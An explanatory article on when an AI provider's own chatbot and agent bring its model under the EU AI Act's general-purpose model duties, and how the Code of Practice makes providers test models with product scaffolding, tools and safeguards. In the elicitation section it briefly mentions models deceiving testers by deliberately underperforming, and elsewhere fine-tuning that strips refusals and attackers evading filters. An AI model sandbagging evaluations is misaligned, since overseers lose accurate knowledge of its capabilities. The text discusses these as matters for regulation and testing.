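# When an AI provider's own products fall under the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models

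## Models, AI systems and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished applications such as a CV-sorting tool or a chatbot, and the rules for a system depend largely on what it is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk for systems, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with minimal or no risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different applications are built. The rules for these models depend on what they can do and, for the most advanced ones, on the harm that could follow across the Union.

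Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells developers access to it through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. Those developers build their own products and are responsible for them. The company also uses the model to run its own public chatbot and its own agent, a program that can browse websites, run code and work through a long task without anyone typing. Would the chatbot and the agent trigger the Act's duties for models even if the company had never sold access to the model? And when the company must assess the model's systemic risks, does it have to assess the chatbot and the agent as customers use them, including everything it has built around the model, or only the underlying model?

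### Models and systems

The definitions are in Article 3, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces in full. The Act never defines "AI model", only "general-purpose AI model", which point 63 describes as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider brings the model to market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *General-purpose AI models*, an explainer from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts general-purpose models with a model that does one narrow job, such as spotting faulty components on a production line.

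That definition leaves borderline cases open to dispute, so the Commission has added a rule of thumb. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. However, a model above that threshold may be too specialised to qualify, and one below it may still be general enough.

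Point 1 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under *Recital 97*, a model on its own is a component, and it becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The company's chatbot is therefore an AI system. It is also a "general-purpose AI system" under point 66, because it is based on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes.

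Under point 3, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. Placing on the market means making the system or model available in the Union for the first time, and making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for its first use in the Union, either to a deployer (the organisation using it) or for the provider's own use.

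Under Article 3, only an AI system can be put into service. A bank that builds an AI tool for its own staff has put a system into service and is therefore its provider, even though it sold nothing. A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing the model on the market, and the definitions alone do not settle whether it has done so when it uses the model only in its own products.

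The Act's definitions at least show that the legislature considered companies that build AI systems on their own models. Point 68 defines a "downstream provider" as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, including a model that is "provided by themselves and vertically integrated". A company that builds a chatbot on its own model is therefore its own downstream provider, and the Act attaches different duties to each of its two legal roles.

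### What goes around the model

A language model takes in text (often images or sound as well) and produces more text. Nearly everything else a customer sees comes from ordinary software around the model.

Tools are functions that this software lets the model call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example for a web search. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. Tools can also let a model run code, read files, send e-mail or operate a browser. Without tools, a model can write commands to attack a server or back it up, but they have no effect until a person runs them.

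What chatbot companies call memory is usually software that saves facts or summaries from earlier conversations and inserts the relevant ones into new conversations. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same, and only the information it receives changes. This lets a chatbot take up a subject that a user raised months ago, when the same model would otherwise start each conversation from nothing.

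Scaffolding is the broader term for the software around the model in such a product. It breaks a task into steps, calls tools, selects what to keep in the model's limited input and feeds the results back to the model, often in a loop that runs until the task is finished. An agent is roughly a model running in such a loop. A chatbot and an agent can differ only in their scaffolding, so it matters a great deal whether a risk assessment covers the scaffolding or only the model.

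### Systemic risk

The heavier duties apply only to a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), that risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning through the businesses and products that build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

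Point 64 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the field advances. Since nobody can measure this moving frontier directly, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In the same notification, it can argue that its model nevertheless lacks such capabilities or poses no systemic risk. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), from the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions benchmark results and scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training)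 as possible evidence. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The presumption depends only on the compute used to train a model. Giving a finished model a browser, a code interpreter and a long memory does not change that figure, so product features do not push a model over the 10^25 threshold. At most, they may affect what the provider has to do once the model is over it.

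### The duties in Article 55(1)

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55(1) adds four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

Point (a) of *Article 55* requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document "adversarial testing of the model", in which people or programs deliberately try to make it misbehave. Under point (b), the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level that could arise from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, and must examine the sources of those risks. Point (c), as the European Commission summarises it, requires the provider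 to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Most of the disagreement over products is about the word "use" in point (b). People almost always use a model through a chatbot, an agent or some other program, so a provider that assesses risks from use has to look at some system. Point (c) also suggests that providers must look at systems, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to death, serious harm or certain other damage. Under that definition, the incidents a model provider must report are those that happen in a system.

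Other wording ties the obligations more closely to the model. Point (a) requires testing "of the model", and a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of general-purpose models. A flaw in the chatbot's login page that exposes thousands of private conversations is a serious product failure, but point (b) does not cover it because it has nothing to do with what the model can do. An agent that finds and exploits security holes in other people's servers is much harder to classify. The skill is in the model, but it does damage only because the company connected the model to tools.

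Point (b) can be read in at least three ways. On a model-only reading, the duty covers the underlying model, whatever product contains it. On a model-in-context reading, the risk must still come from the model, but the provider must assess that risk in the settings where people use the model, including any tools and scaffolding. On a whole-product reading, the provider must assess the integrated product itself. Based on the articles alone, the model-only reading is hard to reconcile with the word "use", and the whole-product reading is hard to reconcile with the definition of systemic risk. It is less clear how far the model-in-context reading extends, and settling that requires texts with less legal force.

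### Which texts bind

The Act's articles bind everyone they address because the Act is an EU regulation. A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", to use the standard wording that ends the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definitions above. In Article 3, it rewrote only the entry on safety components and added two entries on smaller companies.

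Recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles. They are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as the independent guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Their status matters here because the passage on models that a company keeps inside its own products is in recital 97, not in an article.

The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose models (the Guidelines) have less legal authority than the recitals. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes them as "not legally binding" but adds that they will guide enforcement. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may disagree with the Guidelines, but the Commission can fine it and has already announced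 which interpretation it will apply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) is voluntary. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Complying with a harmonised European standard, once one exists, gives a provider a legal presumption that it meets the duties the standard covers, but following the Code gives no such presumption. Recital 41 of the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve them by implementing act, a formal legal instrument.

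A company has the same duties under Article 55 whether or not it signs the Code. A non-signatory must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess (see the end of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). But where the Code calls for a provider to examine more of a product than Article 55 requires, signatories have chosen to do the extra work, and nobody can hold a non-signatory to it.

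### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, Euronews reported (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's list as of September 2026 had 21 names. It includes most of the large Western companies that sell both a model and products of their own: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

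xAI, the developer of Grok, appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the rest of the Code "overreach", according to TechInformed, and has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. For systemic risk it stands where the full signatories stand.

Meta did not sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, and was still a non-signatory at the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). TechInformed found no Chinese company on the first list of signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the later one. Any of these companies could still sign, since there is no deadline according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code.

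### Dates

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. During that year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, offered to work with them informally and promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines.

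The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for models. The model rules are therefore already enforceable for the company with the chatbot and the agent, while the high-risk rules, if they cover its products at all, are more than a year away.

Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The deadline depends on when the model reached the market. On a plain reading, a company that launches a new chatbot in 2026 keeps the later deadline for the underlying model if it was already selling that model in the EU in July 2025.

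## A provider's own chatbot: when model obligations begin

OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and the French company Mistral AI (Le Chat) all run their chatbots on models they trained themselves. All three also sell developers access to their models, which is enough to trigger the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Whether a chatbot alone would trigger them matters when a company puts a new model into its chatbot before offering it to developers, or never offers it to them.

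### From the chatbot to the model

Suppose a company trains a language model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and launches it in the EU only as a chatbot, on a website and in a phone app. Nobody outside the company can download the model or reach it through an API.

The model is general-purpose by the Commission's rule of thumb, since its training took 600 times the required 10^23 FLOP. The chatbot is an AI system, and the company makes it available on the Union market by offering it to users there, even if it charges nothing. Under Recital 97, when a provider "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and makes that system available or puts it into service, "that model should be considered to be placed on the market".

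Section 3.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists examples of placing a model on the market, including a chatbot with a web interface and a mobile app in an app store, as well as APIs, downloads and cloud services. The Commission had already taken this position in its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Both documents also discuss models that a company uses only for internal processes, which recital 97 partly exempts. On the Commission's reading, our company has placed its model on the market once people in the EU can open the chatbot.

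The company now has duties for both the model and the chatbot. For the model, it has the duties of every model provider and, because the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the four in Article 55(1). For the chatbot, it must follow the rules for systems of that kind. One example is the ban, added in the Omnibus, on systems that foreseeably generate intimate images of real people without their consent, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Filters and usage restrictions in the chatbot can help the company comply with that ban, but they do not replace the model's documentation. A company established outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market, which here means before the chatbot opens to EU users.

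The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. It expects providers of models this size to assess systemic risk continuously from then on, long before launch. They should estimate the training compute before the run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

Starting these duties before launch fits awkwardly with Article 3(3), under which a company becomes a provider only by placing the model on the market. Article 52(1) accounts for the early notification, because it applies as soon as a company knows that its model will meet the threshold, but it does not explain why risk assessment should start at the same point. The Commission seems to expect a company training a model "with a view to placing it on the market" to carry out a provider's duties before it legally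 becomes one.

### Does the rule hold without the recital?

A company seeking to keep a chatbot-only model outside these duties would point out that the rule on providers' own models is in a recital, which is not binding on its own. The Guidelines add little independent support, since the Commission took the rule from the recital. In its April 2025 consultation paper, reproduced by the think tank Open Future (2025), the Commission announced that the Guidelines would build on recital 97, among others.

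The company could then argue from the articles alone. Under Article 3(9) and (10), placing a model on the market requires supplying it, and the company has supplied only a chatbot. A carmaker does not sell engines just because it builds its own, and the Act distinguishes models from systems. The articles also apply the term "putting into service" to systems but not to models, so the legislature could have covered models inside a company's own products and did not. One of the model duties even looks pointless here, because Article 53(1)(b) requires documentation for companies that build on the model, and the only such company is the provider itself.

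These arguments are reasonable but weak for a public chatbot. Article 3(10) covers supply "for distribution or use", and someone who types a question into a chatbot is using the model. An API customer is in a similar position, because the model stays on the developer's servers and only its output comes back. If this kind of access did not count as supplying the model, the model rules would cover little beyond models that people can download or copy. Article 3(63) also applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which implies, in the binding text itself, that a model can be placed on the market in several ways.

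Article 3(68) gives the rule some further support. It counts a company that builds on its own model as a downstream provider, which means a company can provide a model to itself. This weakens the comparison with the carmaker. But point 68 defines a kind of system provider, imposes no duty and does not mention placing a model on the market, so it could not establish the rule on its own.

For a public chatbot, the articles allow two readings, and recital 97 supports the one that better fits the word "use". The argument for that reading is weaker when only the company's own staff use the system, because the company supplies nothing to anyone outside it.

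The European Commission does not appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), whose page lists only the text of 18 July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has separately published answers to frequent questions, including some on models that another company modifies. One passage of the Guidelines is out of date because it mentions the power to approve codes by implementing act, which the Omnibus removed, but nothing in section 3.1 depends on that passage.

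### Another firm's chatbot

If the company does sell API access and a software firm in Lisbon uses it to build a chatbot that works just like the company's own, the European Commission treats the company as the provider of the model and the Lisbon firm as the provider of the system. The Lisbon firm does not have to evaluate the model for systemic risk or publish a summary of its training content. It can also complain to the AI Office if the company breaks the model rules.

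The developer might instead supply the model only to a firm in Toronto, which builds a chatbot and offers it to people in the EU. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the chatbot is, even though nobody has supplied the model separately there, and it treats the developer as the model's provider. A customer's decision to enter the EU can therefore bring the developer under the Act.

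The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model, including its integration into systems meant for the EU. If the Toronto firm opens its chatbot to EU users anyway, the Commission considers that firm the model's provider. The firm would then have to document and assess a model it did not train and may never have had on its own computers.

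This last rule is harder to defend than the one on a provider's own chatbots. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the Toronto firm did neither. The rule may still work as a deterrent, since few firms could meet the duties without the developer's help.

A developer that offers its own chatbot in the EU places the underlying model on the EU market, even if an exclusion clause forbids all its API customers to serve Europeans.

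### Training after launch

Companies often keep training a model after launch to correct faults or improve its capabilities. The legal effect depends heavily on who does the training.

When a provider trains its own model further, or has someone do so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the training takes. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares this final text with the Commission's draft, under which a provider's own modification could create a new model. Under the final text, the provider updates its existing documentation and continues its existing risk assessment.

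Compute used to train a model further after launch still counts towards its total. If a company launches a chatbot on a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 3 × 10^24 to train it further, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25. This is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a later deadline, which the Commission applies throughout their lifecycle. Because the idea of a model is broad, a company could apparently keep improving an old model and retain that deadline, provided it did not start a new pre-training run.

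It is less clear whether distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a separate model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. But its rules for counting compute call the larger model a "parent" and let the provider leave out the compute used to train that parent, which suggests the two models are separate.

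Another firm that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A firm that fine-tunes a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP remains a system provider if it uses 10^23 FLOP, which is one two-hundredth of the 2 × 10^25 threshold for becoming a model provider. A firm that uses 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties, although its technical documentation need only cover the modification. If the original developer did the same fine-tuning, the result would still count as the same model, with a training total of 8.5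 × 10^25 FLOP.

The threshold is high enough that a firm could use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model, more than enough to make a newly trained model presumptively systemic, and still not become a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that few modifications are likely to reach it. The Commission set the threshold as a proportion because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But some dangerous changes, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, could fall far below it. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, has published an expert study on judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead of by compute.

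Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider is responsible for the smaller modifications another firm makes, unless that firm markets the modified model under its own name. The Guidelines do not state this, and it would be a considerable burden to impose by implication.

If the modifying firm does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. In our example, the substitute is about a sixth of the real threshold. A firm planning to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the substitute but not the real threshold, so it has good reason to find out the original compute. It may be able to estimate that figure by multiplying the number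 of parameters by the number of training tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) and then by six. With 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer may keep control of the parameters throughout. The Commission regards that control as an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so the fine-tuning could count as the developer's own.

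### When users count towards designation

A chatbot can also affect whether its model is classified as posing systemic risk. For example, a popular chatbot might run on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. The Commission can still use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate the model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) explains that two of those criteria concern users. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold. Point (e), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes the tools a model can access.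 Product features can therefore count in a designation.

A model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach, but the Commission must still decide whether to designate it as a model with systemic risk. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider that it has designated the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

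If offering a chatbot makes its model available, businesses with chatbot accounts should count as users of the model. Röttger and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a study for the Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position. They add together the users of every system that gives access to a model, so the Lisbon firm's customers would count towards the developer's model too. They count only people who send the model something and get a response, not those who just read an article it wrote. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a separate user count.

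Users are counted per model, which complicates the count for a chatbot that offers several models. Röttger and colleagues treat a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a separate model. Under the Commission's approach to the model lifecycle, however, all versions from one pre-training run would seem to count as one model, so their users would be counted together.

It is also uncertain whether a model with unremarkable capabilities can be designated as posing systemic risk mainly because many people use it. Röttger and colleagues argue that widespread use creates its own risks, such as political bias repeated across millions of conversations, even if the model is far less capable than the most advanced ones. Recital 111 supports this view, since it treats significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to those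 capabilities. A provider designated mainly for its number of users would have a serious argument against the decision, though the Commission could answer that Article 51(1)(b) expressly allows it to rely on equivalent impact.

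## What the Code of Practice requires providers to assess

Once a chatbot has brought its model under Article 55(1)(b), the provider must assess systemic risks from the model's use. But the article does not specify whether to test the model alone or together with the tools and software that customers get. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives the most detailed answer in its Safety and Security chapter, which sets out the assessment step by step for signatories.

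In Recital (b) of that chapter, signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant only for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But they also recognise that their assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing resources available at inference time (when the finished model is running). These matter because they can all change the model's effects, for example by making its safeguards more or less effective.

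The two statements are compatible because one is about who has duties under the chapter and the other is about what those providers have to examine. Similarly, a tyre manufacturer is not responsible for the whole car, but it still has to test its tyres at the speeds and loads of the cars that will use them. The Code's glossary, measures and appendices set out how much of the surrounding system a provider needs to include when it assesses an AI model.

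### Which versions count as the model

In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and add that one model may have many versions. Versions may have different fine-tuning, different safeguards or "access to different tools". The same model with and without a browser therefore counts as two versions, even if the parameters are identical.

For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. The company with the chatbot and the agent would probably have to consider the version in the agent, because its tools let it do the most. It would also have to consider the chatbot's version if millions of people use it, and any version without safeguards that its researchers keep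 for testing.

A company could object, with some force, that this stretches the word "model". The software that connects a model to a browser looks like one of the further components that, under recital 97, turn a model into a system. Under the glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's if the two conflict. But even a successful objection would not help a signatory much, because the Code also brings tools into the assessment in ways that do not depend on the glossary.

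### Product features as sources of risk

Before testing anything, a signatory has to decide which risks to assess. Four are compulsory for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

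Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources", and the Code of Practice lists possible sources in Appendix 1.3. The capabilities it lists include the ability to use tools, including operating a computer. It lists access to tools separately, under affordances. A model in a plain chat window may be able to use a command line but have no access to one. If the provider gives it access, its capabilities stay the same but its affordances change, and the risk may change too.

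Appendix 1.3.3, which covers affordances and other sources of risk, lists many of the features that distinguish one product from another. They include access to tools, extra computing power, other AI systems and physical systems such as critical infrastructure. The appendix also lists the level of human oversight, the provider's release strategy, how easily attackers can remove the model's safeguards, and the number of users, including people who use "an AI system in which the model is integrated". Our company therefore has to treat its chatbot's users as users of the model and consider that its agent may work for hours without anyone approving each step.

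However, a product feature is only a possible source of systemic risk. Under Appendix 1.2.1, the risk must also meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, so it must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A rough check, which is not in the Code, is to imagine the same product running on a much weaker model. The chatbot's faulty login page would do just as much damage, but an agent that can break into well-defended servers would lose most of that ability.

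The check's result is less clear for a companion chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it. Public mental health is one of the examples signatories must draw on when they look for further risks, and a more persuasive model could plausibly make the harm worse. But a fairly weak model with an appealing persona might cause much of the same harm, so a provider could reasonably dispute whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities.

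*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) reports that the second and third drafts of the Code expanded the list of factors that affect systemic risk, adding the speed of harm, cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact, where a few actors can cause great damage. The final text keeps all of these as "contributing characteristics". Carey also criticises a draft that left risks to fundamental rights among "other types of risk for potential consideration". In the final Code, risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types that signatories must consider, but still not among the four compulsory risks. This change matters for products because harms such as discrimination often depend on where a company uses its model.

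For each risk, the signatory then writes scenarios and models how the harm could occur. In a cyber scenario for our company's agent, a criminal might give it a list of hospitals and tell it to find a way into their networks. The attack would depend on the agent's browser, its code execution tool and the number of hours it may run, so a scenario about the model alone would leave out most of the steps.

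### Testing with equivalent tools

Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. The methods can include question sets, red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

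Appendix 3 requires these evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate within the test, and to be reproducible by other researchers. They also need external validity, meaning that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest that providers can show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. If our company tested only the bare model, it would have to record that its customers' version can browse the web and run code, and explain why the results still apply to that version.

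Appendix 3.2 deals with products more directly. It requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, using techniques that reduce the risk that tests miss some of the model's capabilities or that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly. Its examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting scaffolding, tools, rate limits and test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers).

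The appendix then sets two minimum requirements:

- The elicitation must match what the misuse actors in the risk scenario could achieve.
- It must match the model's expected use context, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". To work out that context, signatories look at AI systems that they plan or are considering for the model. They also look at systems in which similar models already run, if they know of them and cannot rule out a similar use of their own model.

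The second requirement is the closest the Code comes to an answer on products. "Planned or considered" covers features that do not exist yet. If our company's product team is considering a browser for the agent, the testers should include one even if the model launches without it. The company may not know what another firm plans for its product, but it can hardly claim not to know its own plans.

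Because the test setting only has to be "equivalent", the company does not have to run its tests inside the finished agent. It can build a test version with comparable tools and a comparable loop for working through tasks, which may give cleaner results because the company can hold everything else constant. But if customers can run twenty copies of the agent in parallel and the testers can run only one, the test setting is not equivalent.

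Through the terms "e.g." and "and/or", the Code presents scaffolding and tool access as examples of the expected use context and does not require both for every test. This gives providers some room, but they must still match that context, which rules out testing an agent's model on its own. However, the agent's ability to fill in web forms may not matter in a test of whether the model knows how to culture a virus.

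The requirement on misuse actors can cover more than the company's own product, because attackers with API access can write their own scaffolding, which may be better than the company's for breaking into networks. If the company sells no API access, most attackers have to work through its chatbot or agent, so the relevant scenarios might be narrower, except for those in which someone steals the model's parameters.

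The Code of Practice does not require a complete set of tests for every product. Signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and the scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A provider with a dozen similar chatbots could test the version with the most tools and explain why testing the others would reveal no further risks. This approach would be harder to defend if another chatbot had weaker safeguards or a very different group of users.

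Appendix 3 applies to the full assessment that signatories carry out before they place the model on the market and repeat when certain changes occur. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests that do not have to meet Appendix 3's standards. Each signatory chooses the trigger points for these tests, such as wider user access or new affordances.

Evaluators were already testing models with scaffolding before the Code required it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives its researchers a checklist that covers prompt design, building agent scaffolds and the proper use of external tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices, including flexible token limits in cyber tests, with Appendix 3.2. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, has written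 an example safety framework for developers that incorporates the Code's standards on elicitation and validity.

### Computing budgets, time and access

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, testers must have "adequate" compute, including enough for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The Code sets no minimum computing budget in FLOP or euros. Testers also need adequate staff and engineering support. The engineers' work includes finding software bugs and refusals that could make the model look less capable than it is.

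The result of a test on an agent can depend on the testing budget, which limits how many attempts the agent gets and how long it runs. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular server on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will most likely report a failure. A customer who lets the agent try twenty times has a chance of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of at least one success. Similarly, a test that stops after half an hour can miss what the agent does in its eighth hour. A provider that sells long runs should therefore run long tests, although the Code leaves the exact amount of testing to the provider's judgement.

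Testers also need enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and its internal activations. They should also get the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model before a user types anything. A chatbot and an agent may have different system prompts, so these prompts also give testers information about the provider's products.

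Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too, with adequate access, information and time. A signatory can do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty in its decision. The Code gives these evaluators access to the model but does not mention the finished product. Because "model" includes versions with different tools, an evaluator studying cyber-attacks could reasonably ask for the version used in the agent. It is less clear that the evaluator could insist on seeing the agent's scaffolding.

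Signatories can also skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also have no known difference in affordances that could foreseeably increase the risk. If our company first offered only a chatbot and then put an equally capable new model into an agent, equal benchmark scores would not be enough for the new model to qualify.

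### Filters and other safeguards

Many safeguards are part of the product. The examples in Measure 5.1 include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. A company may use the same model with different filters for its chatbot, its agent and its API customers.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their conclusion about a risk depends on it. Suppose our company finds that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but considers the risk acceptable because a filter in the chatbot blocks such requests. It must then test the filter against people trying to get round it. It would also need evidence for the agent, which gives attackers more ways to get text to the model than a chat window does because it reads web pages and files.

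If the company found instead that the model could not give meaningful help even with full elicitation and no safeguards, it could largely ignore the filter when assessing this risk. A provider's argument for releasing a model therefore partly determines how much of the product it must examine. A provider that relies on the model's limits mainly has to test the model and its tools rigorously, while one that relies on safeguards must also examine the product's filters and access controls.

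The final decision is still about the model. The Code of Practice requires signatories to define risk levels based on the model's capabilities, and they may add other measures such as propensities or risk estimates. Signatories then decide whether to proceed with developing the model, making it available or using it. If the risk is unacceptable, they can restrict how they offer the model or withdraw it. For example, a provider that uses the model in both a chatbot and an agent might keep the chatbot available and hold back the agent until its safeguards improve.

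### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The full report covers how people use the model and are expected to use it, which versions the company offers, and how their risks differ. It also includes the test results, a description of how the company elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

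Measure 7.3 also requires the company to explain its "uncertainties and assumptions" about how the model would be used and integrated into AI systems. A developer that sells API access must guess much of this. For its own agent, the company knows the planned tools, running-time limits and intended customers, so the AI Office can reasonably expect specific information. The report must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place to the risks when the model is fully elicited.

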